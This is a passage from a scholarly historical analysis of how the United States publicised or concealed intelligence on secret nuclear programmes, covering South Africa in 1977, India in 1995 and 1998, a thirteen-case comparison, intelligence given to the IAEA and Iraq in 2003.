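Publicity sped up the plan. Farley warned that other governments were looking to Washington for early action, and that the situation might become uncontrollable if one of them took it to the UN Security Council. A draft reply to Moscow asked the Soviets to avoid any step in the next week that might interfere with the plan. Pretoria showed no sign of hurrying. On 19 August Henry Richardson of the National Security Council staff interpreted the calm reply of Brand Fourie, a senior South African official, as stonewalling. He guessed in *South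 African Nuclear Problem* (Richardson, 1977) that the South Africans might be clearing the site of incriminating material.

Vance stopped pressing for an inspection the same day. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977), he told the embassy that Washington would take South Africa's word for now because so little time was left. It wanted three assurances, "to be made public if necessary": that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that no nuclear test of any kind would take place in the country. If Fourie offered an inspection, the Americans were to say that a team was ready but still ask for the three assurances.

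The clearest effect of publicity in the South African files was on Washington, the enforcer. An inspection might have settled what the site was for, but Washington could not count on having a result before delegates met in Lagos. It could get an assurance from Pretoria in time and read it out. Without the TASS report, the administration might have held out for an inspection, although Pretoria might well have refused one.

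American officials also considered using publicity as a threat. In a telegram of 20 August, the State Department (1977) proposed telling Pretoria that unless the assurances arrived by Monday, Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, would make a public statement in Lagos. The proposal needed White House approval. The assurances came by that Monday, so the threat may have helped if the embassy delivered it. But South Africa also stood to lose its nuclear cooperation with the United States, which could also explain the timing.

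### A denial that suited both sides

On Monday, 22 August, Joseph Nye and two colleagues sent Christopher a memorandum for Carter, released with Nye, Harrop and Kreisberg (1977), *South African Nuclear Issue*. It welcomed the assurances as a first step but explained why they were worth little. The evidence still pointed to a test site. Joining the NPT would not open the Kalahari facility to inspectors, because South Africa had declared no nuclear material there. Safeguards normally took 18 months to come into force, and the enrichment plant could keep producing highly enriched uranium in the meantime. A telegram sent to Tokyo the same day, in the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), was more cautious still and referred to "interim partial assurances".

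The memorandum also warned that if the public learned that Washington had confirmed the Soviet charge and then settled for a promise, African states might accuse the United States of complicity. Other governments might conclude that they too could build a test site, or even assemble a bomb, so long as they did not explode one. American officials were describing something close to the pessimism mechanism, but they attributed the harm to a weak response to the violation. News of the site would do much less damage if people also heard that the United States had forced South Africa to close it.

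Carter made the assurances public at a press conference on 23 August. The South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported home that he had also called on Pretoria to accept international safeguards and stop trying to develop an explosive. The next day Prime Minister John Vorster told a party meeting in Cape Town that the West had double standards, since the Soviet Union was reported to have just exploded its fifth device of the year (NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. bitterly attacks Western ‘hypocrisy’*). On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent its embassies the denials and Vorster's speech. By 30 August American officials were telling reporters that their own photographs had shown a testing tower (Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*). Vance had shared this confirmation with Paris on 14 August, so it reached the newspapers within about two weeks.

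Carter administration officials discussed demanding that South Africa dismantle the site. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, rejected this as "too much to ask". Carter wanted to prevent a test, and he wrote on a memorandum that if the South Africans had to lie about their plans, the United States should "let them save face". *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) relays both remarks from the National Security Archive's account of the released files.

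Carter's note suggests a drawback of disclosure that is nearly absent from the theories in the previous section. He wanted to leave Pretoria a way out, which was to deny falsely that it had planned a test. The more evidence Washington published, the harder it would have been for South Africa to back down while maintaining that denial. A government that mainly wants to prevent a test may therefore have reason to accept a denial it does not believe.

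On 6 September, Carter approved a demarche urging Pretoria to commit publicly to the NPT and, in the meantime, to accept safeguards at the enrichment plant (White House's *South Africa* (1977)). That month, Nye told British officials that Washington preferred to press for NPT membership and stop asking what the Kalahari facility was for (Wilson Center's *Draft Letter to B. Cardledge* (1977)).

### What South Africa did next

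American intelligence agencies had not expected the pressure to end the programme. Brzezinski (1977) gave Carter their assessment in *Information Items* on 22 August. The agencies thought Vorster might briefly delay a test, but that no foreseeable circumstances would make the country stop developing a bomb. They also saw no credible Western threat that would prevent a test once South Africa's leaders had decided on one.

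Three days later Brzezinski sent Carter a second set of *Information Items* (1977), which gave the State Department's possible explanations for South Africa's assurances. South Africa might have given in to pressure and stopped its weapons work, though the department thought this unlikely. It might be stalling until it was ready to test. The department favoured a third explanation, that South Africa would wait to see how strongly the West felt. The department thought South Africa might have concluded that the publicised discovery of the site helped it nearly as much as a test would, because foreigners would suspect that it had the bomb and nobody could prove its assurances false.

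Later evidence suggests that once the Kalahari site was public, the South African government found a use for the suspicion it created. According to the South African note-taker, foreign minister Pik Botha told President Reagan in May 1981 that his country could not join the NPT because doing so would end speculation about a South African bomb and remove a valuable deterrent. In 2010 Botha told Rabinowitz that some in the government had expected foreign intelligence services to find out about the device and be frightened by it. This does not show that South Africa wanted anyone to find the site in 1977, since Botha was speaking 33 years later and Pretoria's behaviour at the time of the discovery looked more like embarrassment.

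In a later message, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Moscow told Washington that South Africa was still developing weapons, finishing the equipment for one test site and building another. Some eight months after the discovery, American analysts were still far from certain what the South Africans were doing, according to the U.S. intelligence community's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*.

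It is also unclear what the pressure prevented. Bidgood and Potter conclude that cooperation between the superpowers stopped a test in 1977, though not South Africa's acquisition of weapons. According to a later assessment released by the CIA, South Africa had probably built at least one test device by then, complete except for the highly enriched uranium, but probably had no significant quantity of that material before late 1978. If so, a nuclear explosion in August 1977 was close to impossible, and the intelligence agencies were probably wrong to assume that South Africa could test within weeks. The pressure may still have prevented a test planned for later, when the uranium was ready, but the absence of an explosion that autumn is poor evidence that it worked.

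Testing came up again in the 1980s. Botha says he promised Reagan in 1981 that South Africa would never test without telling Washington first. In return he wanted the Americans to stop discouraging France from supplying fuel for the nuclear power station at Koeberg. The fuel arrived after a complicated exchange in 1982. Rabinowitz thinks the promise probably helped, but notes that the American summary of the visit does not mention it. Around 1988 officials of Armscor, the state arms company, proposed a test. Botha says that he threatened to resign, citing his promise to Reagan, and that the president backed him. No one else has published an account of that meeting. If he is right, a private bargain restrained South Africa at that point, and the United States had given up some of its leverage over the programme to make it.

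According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993 that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and was working on a seventh when his government halted the programme and destroyed the devices. The country therefore built its arsenal after its test site had become public knowledge, and without ever holding an acknowledged test.

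### India in December 1995

In India's case, the US government had the intelligence first and tried to keep it out of the news. Preparations at the Pokhran test site in the Thar Desert began in November 1995. India's nuclear scientists and the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) were pressing Prime Minister Narasimha Rao to test. The released files, edited by Burr, show the following sequence.

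| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | The State Department orders a demarche expressing "grave concerns" | Nothing |
| 11 December | Washington instructs its arms control director to ask Japan to urge India not to test | Nothing |
| 12–13 December | Analysts watch at least two spots at the site and see a thick cable replaced by two thinner ones | Nothing |
| Within days of the demarche order | Ambassador Frank Wisner shows a satellite photograph to A. N. Varma, Rao's principal secretary, and warns that a test would "backfire" | Nothing known |
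| Mid-December | President Clinton telephones Rao, who says India will act "responsibly" | Nothing known |
| 15 December | Officials draft a request to China and talking points for Congress | The New York Times publishes Tim Weiner's story |
| 16 December | | The Washington Post follows with its own story |
| 20 January 1996 | The State Department sends talking points for a Clinton letter seeking Rao's support for a ban on nuclear tests | |
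| 24 January 1996 | State Department intelligence finds a test unlikely | |

Burr does not give an exact day for the photograph or for Clinton's call. The talking points drafted on 15 December already describe Wisner's demarche as delivered, so India had received the American warning, probably with the photograph, by the time the story appeared or within hours of it.

In its instructions for the talks in Japan, the State Department opposed publicity because a public statement "would be counterproductive". Burr takes this to mean that a statement would show India what the Americans knew. But under a broad definition of publicity, such as Carnegie and Carson's, telling other governments counts, so asking Japan for help already made the matter public.

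The word "leak", which Burr uses, fits imperfectly because Weiner's lead came from a non-government expert. An outsider may have told Weiner where to look, but a reporter would normally need someone in government to confirm the headline's claim that the United States suspected a test. Burr does not identify such a person. The Indians who believed that Washington had planted the story were apparently wrong, but their mistake may have mattered because they would have seen the article as another American warning, this time a public one.

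After publication, the State Department worried first about Pakistan. In *Possible Indian Nuclear Test* (1995), a draft telegram to Beijing dated 15 December, officials feared that the report would encourage Pakistan to do something that endangered American non-proliferation efforts. They wanted China, Pakistan's partner, to urge restraint. The threat mechanism worried them within hours of the disclosure because intelligence reports suggested that Pakistan was considering enriching uranium beyond the level that reactors use, or had already started, although Pakistani officials denied it. Burr reports no Pakistani response to the story itself. The released document is only a draft, so it does not show whether China received the request.

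### Why Rao did not test

American policymakers assumed that Rao could be talked out of a test, and some later writers say he was. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, writes that India pulled back in 1995 because of American pressure after satellites discovered the preparations. In *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, an account of how India fooled American agencies, the former intelligence analyst Clark (2021) likewise writes that India agreed to suspend its preparations after Wisner's visit.

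The officials applying the pressure were less confident. On 11 December 1995 Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the American arms control agency, wrote that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind, and that doing so would take a "concerted intervention by all the major states". By 15 December, however, other officials believed that Rao had made no such decision. If they were right, neither the demarche nor the newspaper report can have reversed a decision to test.

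Steven Ghitelman, a South Asia expert in the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote the finding of 24 January 1996. He thought Rao could resist the demands for a test because Rao wanted to avoid sanctions, continue opening up the economy and deal with foreign pressure to support a test ban. It would be "vintage Rao", he wrote, to let the scientists prepare but never authorise a test. Burr agrees, and cites Rao's own ambivalence about nuclear weapons as another reason.

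American pressure and fear of sanctions are partly the same explanation. Wisner's warning that a test would backfire presumably carried weight because India had loans and trade to lose. Rao would have known without the warning that sanctions were likely, but it may have made them seem more certain. If he was still undecided, the warning would have given him a good reason to keep waiting.

The newspaper story has the least support of the possible causes. Showing that it changed the outcome would require evidence that Rao was ready to test on 14 December and no longer ready a few days later, and the released papers contain none. The story could even have made restraint harder by allowing the BJP to say that Rao was taking orders from Washington. It might also have helped him by drawing in other governments, although American diplomats were already recruiting them before it appeared.

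Events in 1996 suggest that disclosure of India's earlier test preparations did not deter its next prime minister. After Rao lost office, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the BJP held the post for less than two weeks and authorised preparations for a nuclear test. He stopped only because his government fell. He knew that American satellites had seen the previous preparations and that a newspaper had printed the story. That August he asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that American arguments would not persuade him or his party.

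The comparison is imperfect because India's politics had changed in the meantime, but it counts against the idea that exposure had restrained India in any lasting way. Although Rao held back, a more determined prime minister went ahead within months of taking office, at the same desert site and under the same satellite surveillance. Rao's caution and his fear of sanctions explain the difference better than the leak does.

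### How India hid the next test

Vajpayee returned to power in 1998, and on 11 May India set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran. It announced two more on 13 May. The first tests surprised the American government completely.

Clark describes in detail how India hid its preparations for nuclear tests, relying largely on press reports. The government told very few people, and even senior cabinet ministers did not know. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, pretending to attend conferences, and reached Pokhran by indirect routes. People at the site used code words in case anyone was listening, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". Indian officials also assured the Americans that there would be no surprise tests.

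India's measures against satellites show the influence of 1995 most clearly. Burr's collection includes e-mails in which analysts discussed what they were seeing at Pokhran in December 1995, and India later hid nearly everything they watched.

| What American analysts watched in 1995 | What Indian teams did in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Cables that might connect to a test device | Covered sensor cables with sand and local plants |
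| Trucks and heavy equipment | Worked at night and returned the equipment to its old parking spots by dawn |
| Groups of people at a drill site | Dressed visiting scientists in fatigues, so that they looked like maintenance troops |
| The test hole and the earth piled up to fill it | Hid the shafts under camouflage netting |

India used a decoy as well. It knew the United States also watched a missile range at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. Indian teams prepared to test a small anti-aircraft missile there but brought in extra equipment to make it look like a launch of the Agni, a much larger ballistic missile. According to a New York Times report that Clark cites, American satellites concentrated on Chandipur and gave Pokhran little or no coverage.

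According to Clark, India learned what the analysts looked for through Wisner's demarche. When the Indians asked why Washington expected a test, Wisner showed them a picture of vehicles and equipment. Delhi could learn from Weiner's story that the Americans suspected something, but the photograph gave it a chance to see which objects had made them suspicious. India therefore probably learned its most useful lesson from private diplomacy.

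Sharing intelligence privately protects a source when the recipient is an ally or an inspector with no reason to help the target. Showing the evidence to the target itself can endanger sources and methods as much as publishing it, and perhaps more if the private version is more detailed. Wisner needed the picture to make his warning believable, but India then learned from it what to cover up. In the South African case, Farley wanted to give Pretoria only a few days to answer a request for inspection, because he feared that with more time it might disguise or alter the site.

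What India had learned explains only part of the surprise of 1998. Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning but that nobody analysed them in time. This fits poorly with the story that satellites were lured away to Chandipur, and it means the camouflage may not have been tested much. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tended to rate India's capability low. They thought Indian scientists would not want to risk a failure, and Burr says this view contributed to the surprise.

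India's restraint in 1995 may have misled the Americans too. Richelson suggests that because India had come close to testing several times and then pulled back, analysts found it easier to doubt that the BJP would carry out its promises. He points out that official explanations of the missed warning in 1998 closely resemble those written after India's first test, in 1974. American intelligence agencies failed to predict that test partly because they gave India low priority and communicated badly among themselves. They missed it even though no ambassador had shown India a photograph beforehand, so the demarche of 1995 probably made a surprise in 1998 more likely but was not necessary for it.

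Pakistan tested on 28 May 1998, 17 days after India began its own tests that month. Washington had feared in 1995 that an Indian test would provoke this reaction. Unless Rao was never going to test in 1995, the warnings and the news story may have helped stop him, and so may also have delayed Pakistan's test.

### A postponed test and a surviving programme

In both cases the United States concentrated on preventing a nuclear test and achieved less on the programme behind it. This focus made sense because governments and seismologists can usually detect a large test, and one would have alarmed neighbouring countries and embarrassed the president. Promising not to test was also easier for the other government than giving up the bomb. South Africa could make that promise and keep enriching uranium, and India could keep its weapons capability without admitting to it.

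"Postponed" describes India better than South Africa. India tested about 29 months after the Times story, under a leader who had wanted to test all along. South Africa never held the test that Moscow had warned about, but it did build nuclear bombs. The American files support the view that outside pressure helped put off both tests. They contain little to suggest that publicity alone did so, and they show that exposure ended neither programme.

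Publicity had a more visible effect on the governments applying the pressure. In 1977 it gave them a deadline and led Washington to accept an unverified promise that it could announce. In 1995 it prompted officials to look for ways to restrain Pakistan. Publicity may also have helped bring other governments into the South African affair, but Moscow had already warned four of them privately.

In August 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated privately over South Africa while Soviet media, including TASS, publicly accused NATO of arming the country. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* shows that on 22 August Washington was keeping Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, informed about its talks with Pretoria. Bidgood and Potter think Moscow may even have put a spy in South Africa at risk by passing on what it knew.

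Some of the documents that might settle these questions are still secret. The State Department's *Sources for Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XVI* calls the Carter Library the most important source on American policy in southern Africa, yet the library's main files on the South African nuclear issue remained closed in 2023, apart from a few items. Reviewers also blacked out parts of Farley's memorandum, including passages that seem to describe the evidence for a test site. Burr's collection has similar gaps. Even a complete American file could not show what Rao told his advisers that December, or why Vorster's government gave the three assurances.

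## What comparisons across many nuclear programmes show

Two cases, India and South Africa, are too few to show whether Washington consistently publicised some programmes and hid others. Carnegie and Carson compared thirteen secret nuclear programmes to test the prediction that an enforcer hides what it knows about a programme only if the target will not give way and other states would follow the target's example.

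### Choosing and rating the cases

The study began with two existing lists of countries that had pursued nuclear weapons. A programme stayed in the study if it had a military purpose, was secret and still active after 1967, and belonged to a state that had not yet revealed a weapon through an acknowledged test or an announcement. Signs of a military purpose included a cabinet-level decision and technology with no civilian use.

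The date ruled out early programmes such as those of France, China and Sweden. Carnegie and Carson excluded Australia because it had explored a bomb after 1967 without actively pursuing one. They also left out Iran, because the case was still open, and Syria, because the United States knew no more than other governments did. Leaving out Iran and Syria makes sense in a study of how Washington used its private knowledge, but a study of the effects of publicity should include Iran, whose programme is probably the most heavily publicised of this century.

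They rated how likely a target was to comply mainly from what American officials wrote at the time, even when those officials turned out to be wrong. They rated the risk that other states would start programmes in response by combining two measures, the regional threat and the fragility of the rule against new arsenals. The regional threat was low if Washington thought no other state was likely to react, medium if one might, and high if several might. They judged the rule most fragile in 1968–78, stronger in 1979–90 and strongest from 1991. The overall risk was high if either measure was high, and low otherwise.

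The table gives their ratings and adds whether each programme produced a weapon.

| Programme | Did Washington expect it to yield? | Regional threat | Washington's choice | Weapon built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | High | Concealed | Yes |
| India | No | High | Concealed | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | High | Concealed | Yes |
| South Africa | No | High | Concealed | Yes |
| Iraq before 1990 | No | High | Concealed | No |
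| Brazil | No | Medium | Publicised | No |
| Argentina | No | Medium | Publicised | No |
| South Korea | Yes | High | Publicised | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | High | Publicised | No |
| North Korea | Yes | High | Publicised | Yes |
| Iraq after 1990 | Yes | High | Publicised | No |
| Libya | Yes | Medium | Publicised | No |
| Algeria | Yes | Low | Publicised | No |

All thirteen cases fit the prediction. If Washington had chosen five programmes to hide at random, the chance of its choosing exactly these five would have been 1 in 1,287. That figure overstates the evidence, because Carnegie and Carson knew what Washington had done when they rated its expectations. However, *Spotlight*, a set of slides by Carnegie and Carson (2014), had already put the same programmes in the same groups nearly four years before the article appeared.

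A simpler rule, that Washington publicised the programmes it expected to stop and hid the rest, fits the cases almost as well. It matches eleven of the thirteen and misses only Brazil and Argentina. The evidence that fear of imitation made a difference therefore rests on two neighbours whose programmes were so closely linked that they are closer to one case than two.

Even those two cases fit the theory only because a medium regional threat counts as low risk. In the model, a single onlooker that would copy the target is enough to make concealment worthwhile, and each of these countries was a potential imitator of the other. If medium counted as high, the theory would wrongly predict concealment in both cases. Carnegie and Carson can fairly reply that American officials thought imitation unlikely.

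### Israel in 1969

From 1960, the United States kept its estimates of Israel's nuclear programme secret. In 1961 it expected Israel to have plutonium by 1965–66 and a weapon about a year later. By 1969 it had concluded that Israel had one.

The United States had threatened to reduce its support for Israel and had offered it security guarantees and military and economic aid. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could politically give up an advantage that the country considered vital and had paid so much for. He also saw no way to force Israel to destroy any devices it already had. Intelligence officials doubted that even a Middle East peace agreement would change Israel's course.

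Joseph Sisco, an American diplomat, wrote in April 1969 that the Arab states might ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and get it, until they could develop weapons of their own. Moscow might find such a request harder to refuse once Israel's arsenal was an established fact. That February, Henry Owen of the State Department's policy planning staff had warned that if Israel's capability became known, technically able countries elsewhere would be more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the NPT. Sisco described the threat mechanism, and Owen's warning also covers the pessimism mechanism.

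In a memorandum to Nixon of 19 July, Kissinger concluded that the United States wanted to keep Israel from having nuclear weapons, but that Israel might have them already. He wrote that Washington could not control the programme and might not want to try, but might still persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret. Kissinger thought secrecy would achieve much of what the United States wanted. He wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", because the international consequences would begin only when the programme became public.

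Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, visited Washington in September, and the two governments reached an understanding. Historians cited by Carnegie and Carson think Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give up its programme or join the NPT, as long as Israel neither tested nor declared a weapon. In October Kissinger reminded Nixon that the president had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons.

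On 18 July 1970 The New York Times reported that the United States assumed Israel had an atomic bomb or the parts for one. Carnegie and Carson found no evidence that anyone had authorised the leak to put pressure on Israel, so they still count the programme as concealed. Owen had expected the news to come out gradually until people took the arsenal for granted, but officials hoped that silence would delay further proliferation by five to ten years.

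Events after the leak give a rough check on officials' fears. The Times wrote that American officials were particularly worried about the pressure on India, Japan and Sweden. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Carnegie and Carson attribute that decision to domestic politics and fear of China. Japan and Sweden never built a bomb. Iraq began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, but their account doesn't connect this to the leak. So there is no clear sign that the leak set off the chain of proliferation officials had feared. Kissinger could have answered that an unconfirmed newspaper report is very different from an acknowledged arsenal, and that official silence was still limiting the pressure on other countries.

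US officials also had a more self-interested motive, since they worried that others would blame the United States for letting Israel develop the bomb.

### Brazil and South Korea

American analysts expected Brazil to resist as firmly as Israel. An intelligence estimate of October 1983 predicted that Brazil would keep opposing any American effort to limit its nuclear ambitions. Seven years earlier a Brazilian embassy official had said, "We know how to resist any and all US pressures." An international coalition against the programme was unlikely, since West Germany and China were helping Brazil, although the Soviet Union opposed the programme.

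Unlike Israel's nuclear programme, Brazil's was likely to provoke a response from only one country, Argentina. Brazil and Argentina had held nuclear talks on and off since 1967, and American intelligence described their relationship as intermittent rivalry, not open hostility. Since few other countries seemed likely to follow Brazil, Washington had little reason to hide the programme and pressed Brazil openly.

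The pressure seems to have done more harm than good. According to Carnegie and Carson, it angered Brazil and Argentina so much that they put aside a quarrel over hydroelectric resources and began to cooperate on nuclear technology. They cite one account in which publicity led Argentina to expand its nuclear capacity. Argentina did end its programme in 1990, but the cause was political change at home.

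In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed with the United States to cancel its order for German reprocessing plants in return for arms and security guarantees, but it withdrew from the agreement after the American press found out. Although Carnegie and Carson mention this only in a footnote, it is one of the few episodes in their study where a disclosure seems to have changed a government's decision by itself, and it made the outcome worse.

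South Korea's region looked about as dangerous as Israel's. An American memorandum of March 1975 warned that a South Korean bomb would affect Japan and could lead the Soviet Union or China to promise North Korea nuclear support. But officials expected Seoul, which depended heavily on the United States, to give way, and the American embassy recommended a "direct, early, and firm approach". Washington therefore used leaks and quiet talks with nuclear suppliers, whereas it had agreed to stay silent about Israel's programme.

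Israel and South Korea were both American partners, so friendship alone does not explain why Washington treated them differently. It also kept quiet about the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. Carnegie and Carson reject the idea that Washington kept quiet to avoid looking weak, because it publicised the programmes of Brazil and Argentina without expecting to stop them. NPT membership does not explain the pattern either, since Washington kept quiet about Iraq, which belonged to the treaty, and publicised the programmes of Brazil, Argentina and Algeria, which did not.

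### What counts as concealment

South Africa is hard to fit into the group of concealed programmes, because Carter spoke publicly about the Kalahari site in August 1977. In their appendix, Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the United States publicised its effort to prevent a test before it began to conceal the programme. They add that Washington then "told the world" that it was responsible for South Africa's decision not to test. They say concealment began in the Reagan years, after worsening relations with Moscow had ended the superpowers' cooperation over South Africa.

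This is historically plausible. Carter openly took a harder line, and the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning* describes a 1978 law that let the president ban nuclear fuel exports to states that refused safeguards on all their facilities. By January 1979, the South African ambassador in Washington expected no more fuel while Carter was in office.

But the explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's definition, under which a concealing government shares no private information "at any time" after the first violation. South Africa began its weapons research in 1974, three years before Carter spoke. Carnegie and Carson divided Iraq into two cases when American policy changed, and could have done the same here. South Africa under Carter would then be a publicised programme that American intelligence did not expect to end, in a region where officials feared other states would copy it. That would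 be evidence against the theory, unless giving up a test qualifies as compliance.

The later silence may also have had a simpler cause, since a government has good reason to say little when it does not know who did something or whether it happened at all. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic that may have been a nuclear test. Carnegie and Carson cite a government memorandum that discussed the danger to non-proliferation of making the event public. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) describes doubts about the ageing satellite's instruments, and air samples and seismic records did not confirm a test. Even if it was a test, no evidence tied it to South Africa, Israel or any other state.

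Pakistan raises a similar problem. Before 1980 the United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan and gave France intelligence about Pakistan's nuclear plans so that France would stop deliveries for a nuclear plant. By the study's definition, that is publicity. Carnegie and Carson write in a note that Washington did not try to hide the programme before 1980, but also that it had decided to conceal it before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both can be true only if officials planned the concealment before the invasion and started it afterwards. The order matters because the invasion made Pakistan an essential partner, and an official finding that Pakistan had the bomb would have triggered a cut in American aid. Carnegie and Carson accept that these motives could have kept Washington silent even if it had no fear that other states would imitate Pakistan.

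Even the clearer cases differ widely. India's 1974 explosion was public knowledge, so Washington concealed its belief that India would go on to make weapons. In the 1980s, American officials ignored signs of a revived Iraqi programme, partly because they wanted more trade. Much of the evidence that officials feared imitation in Iraq's case comes from a 1979 assessment, which Carnegie and Carson use both for the years of concealment and for the publicity after 1990. If South Africa and Pakistan are doubtful, the theory has three fairly clear cases of concealment left, and only in Israel's case did the two governments agree on it.

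### Why the study says little about effects

Carnegie and Carson set out to explain why governments publish intelligence about weapons programmes. In their data, seven of the eight publicised programmes ended without a weapon, while four of the five concealed ones produced one. The gap may reflect Washington's habit of publishing mainly when it expected the target to yield, rather than any effect of publication.

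A fairer comparison would use only the seven programmes that Washington did not expect to stop. The two it publicised, in Brazil and Argentina, both ended without a bomb. However, neither country felt seriously threatened by its neighbour, which made publicity seem safe to Washington and also gave both countries less need for a bomb.

Individual cases are more useful here. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in 1976 under American pressure and a series of leaks, but resumed it in 1987. It stopped again in 1988 after American officials showed its government their intelligence on the programme. That private evidence apparently helped to end the programme, whereas the photograph that Ambassador Wisner showed Indian officials helped India to hide its next test. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security and India did not, which probably explains much of the difference.

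There is even less evidence about the effect of concealment. In a 1984 assessment, the American government said South Africa's programme had caused little contention in Africa, partly because of its low visibility. But the government was judging the results of its own policy, and African leaders could already have heard Carter's public remarks about the programme in 1977.

### Giving intelligence to the inspectors

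*The Disclosure Dilemma* comes closer to measuring an effect. Carnegie and Carson gathered new data on intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

A government that trusts the agency to protect its sources has less reason to withhold a lead, and inspectors can follow it up and report their findings under the agency's own name. A state considering a secret plant then faces a greater risk of inspection. Publishing the intelligence is meant to have much the same effect, by putting pressure on the target and making cheating riskier, but it also exposes the source and may frighten the target's neighbours.

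In 1992, for example, the CIA told the IAEA that satellites had photographed workers in North Korea hurriedly building a storage site for nuclear waste. The satellites had also photographed workers digging trenches in frozen ground near a suspected waste site. The IAEA's governing board focused on the pictures in February 1993. The next month North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and negotiations then led to a freeze on its programme in 1994. The private stage was short, and sharing the evidence led to a crisis before it led to an agreement. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

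Carnegie and Carson count such tips to the IAEA as publicity in their earlier thirteen-case comparison, but treat them as an alternative to publicity in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. Any success that the earlier study appears to credit to publicity may therefore be partly due to private sharing.

The drop in suspected facilities could also mean either that states committed fewer violations or that they hid their work better. A 2017 draft of *The Disclosure Dilemma* claimed "fewer nuclear-related transgressions", but the published version is worded more carefully. Inspectors with more intelligence might be expected to suspect more sites, however, so better hiding may not explain the whole decline.

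Other changes happened at about the same time. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), an American think tank, the IAEA began to look for undeclared activities after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme and the agency learned that Egypt, Iran, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Syria had also failed to declare all their activities. Such inspections might deter secret construction even if no government gave the inspectors intelligence. The end of the Cold War also made it easier to assemble coalitions for sanctions, and Iraq's defeat brought its programme under strict inspection.

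The shock of Iraq may have caused both the reforms and the greater willingness to share intelligence. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that governments strengthened the agency partly because the war had exposed what Washington had hidden about Iraq. The case that better protection of secrets encourages sharing would be strongest if sharing rose soon after the agency improved that protection, and not when it gained wider inspection powers.

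Sharing intelligence privately with the IAEA also makes it harder for other governments to see how the agency reaches its judgements. Carnegie and Carson warn that it gives well-informed states subtle influence. On a related matter, the analyst Mark Hibbs complained in *Intel Inside* (2012) that specialists had spent a decade quietly changing the agency's safeguards system without explaining the changes even to its member states. Some of those states' representatives spoke of an "information deficit", and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that unless the agency overcame it, further reform could be delayed or postponed indefinitely.

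## Governments that published intelligence to change another state's conduct

Governments that give intelligence to the IAEA may get inspectors sent to a site, but foreign parliaments and newspapers never see that intelligence. Governments that want their support have to publish it. The best-known attempt to win support this way, over Iraq in 2003, relied on intelligence that was wrong.

### Iraq, 2003

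When Colin Powell addressed the Security Council on 5 February 2003, he played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs of alleged chemical weapons sites, and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He also said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. George Tenet, the director of Central Intelligence, sat behind him. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted years later that he had invented it.

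The Bush administration made its intelligence on Iraq public mostly to win support for a war it was already preparing. In November 2002, the UN Security Council had given Iraq a final chance to disarm in Resolution 1441, and Washington wanted the members to agree that Iraq had wasted it. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire call this motive "support gains", where a government uses intelligence to justify its own actions, and use "action gains" for attempts to change what a partner does. Washington also sought action gains when it lobbied President Jacques Chirac of France and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien of Canada with its intelligence analysis, but neither country joined the invasion.

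France, Germany and Russia responded to Powell by asking for more time for the inspectors. Ten central and eastern European governments declared their support within about a day, but all ten were waiting or hoping to join NATO, and new members needed the approval of the US Senate. Their statement is therefore weak evidence that the photographs persuaded anyone. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution in late February. They dropped it on 17 March because they could not get the votes, and the invasion began three days later.

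Iraq made some concessions in the weeks after Powell's speech. It accepted flights by American U-2 spy planes on behalf of the inspectors and began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the range the UN allowed. But the inspectors had been demanding both, and a large American army was gathering in Kuwait, so Powell's evidence may have made no difference. Iraq could not have satisfied him on the main charge, that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, because it had none to hand over and its denials were hard to distinguish from lies.

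The model in which an enforcer can publish only real violations leaves out the most damaging case, in which the published intelligence is wrong. In 2003 international inspectors provided an outside check on the claims about Iraq. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded anyway. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

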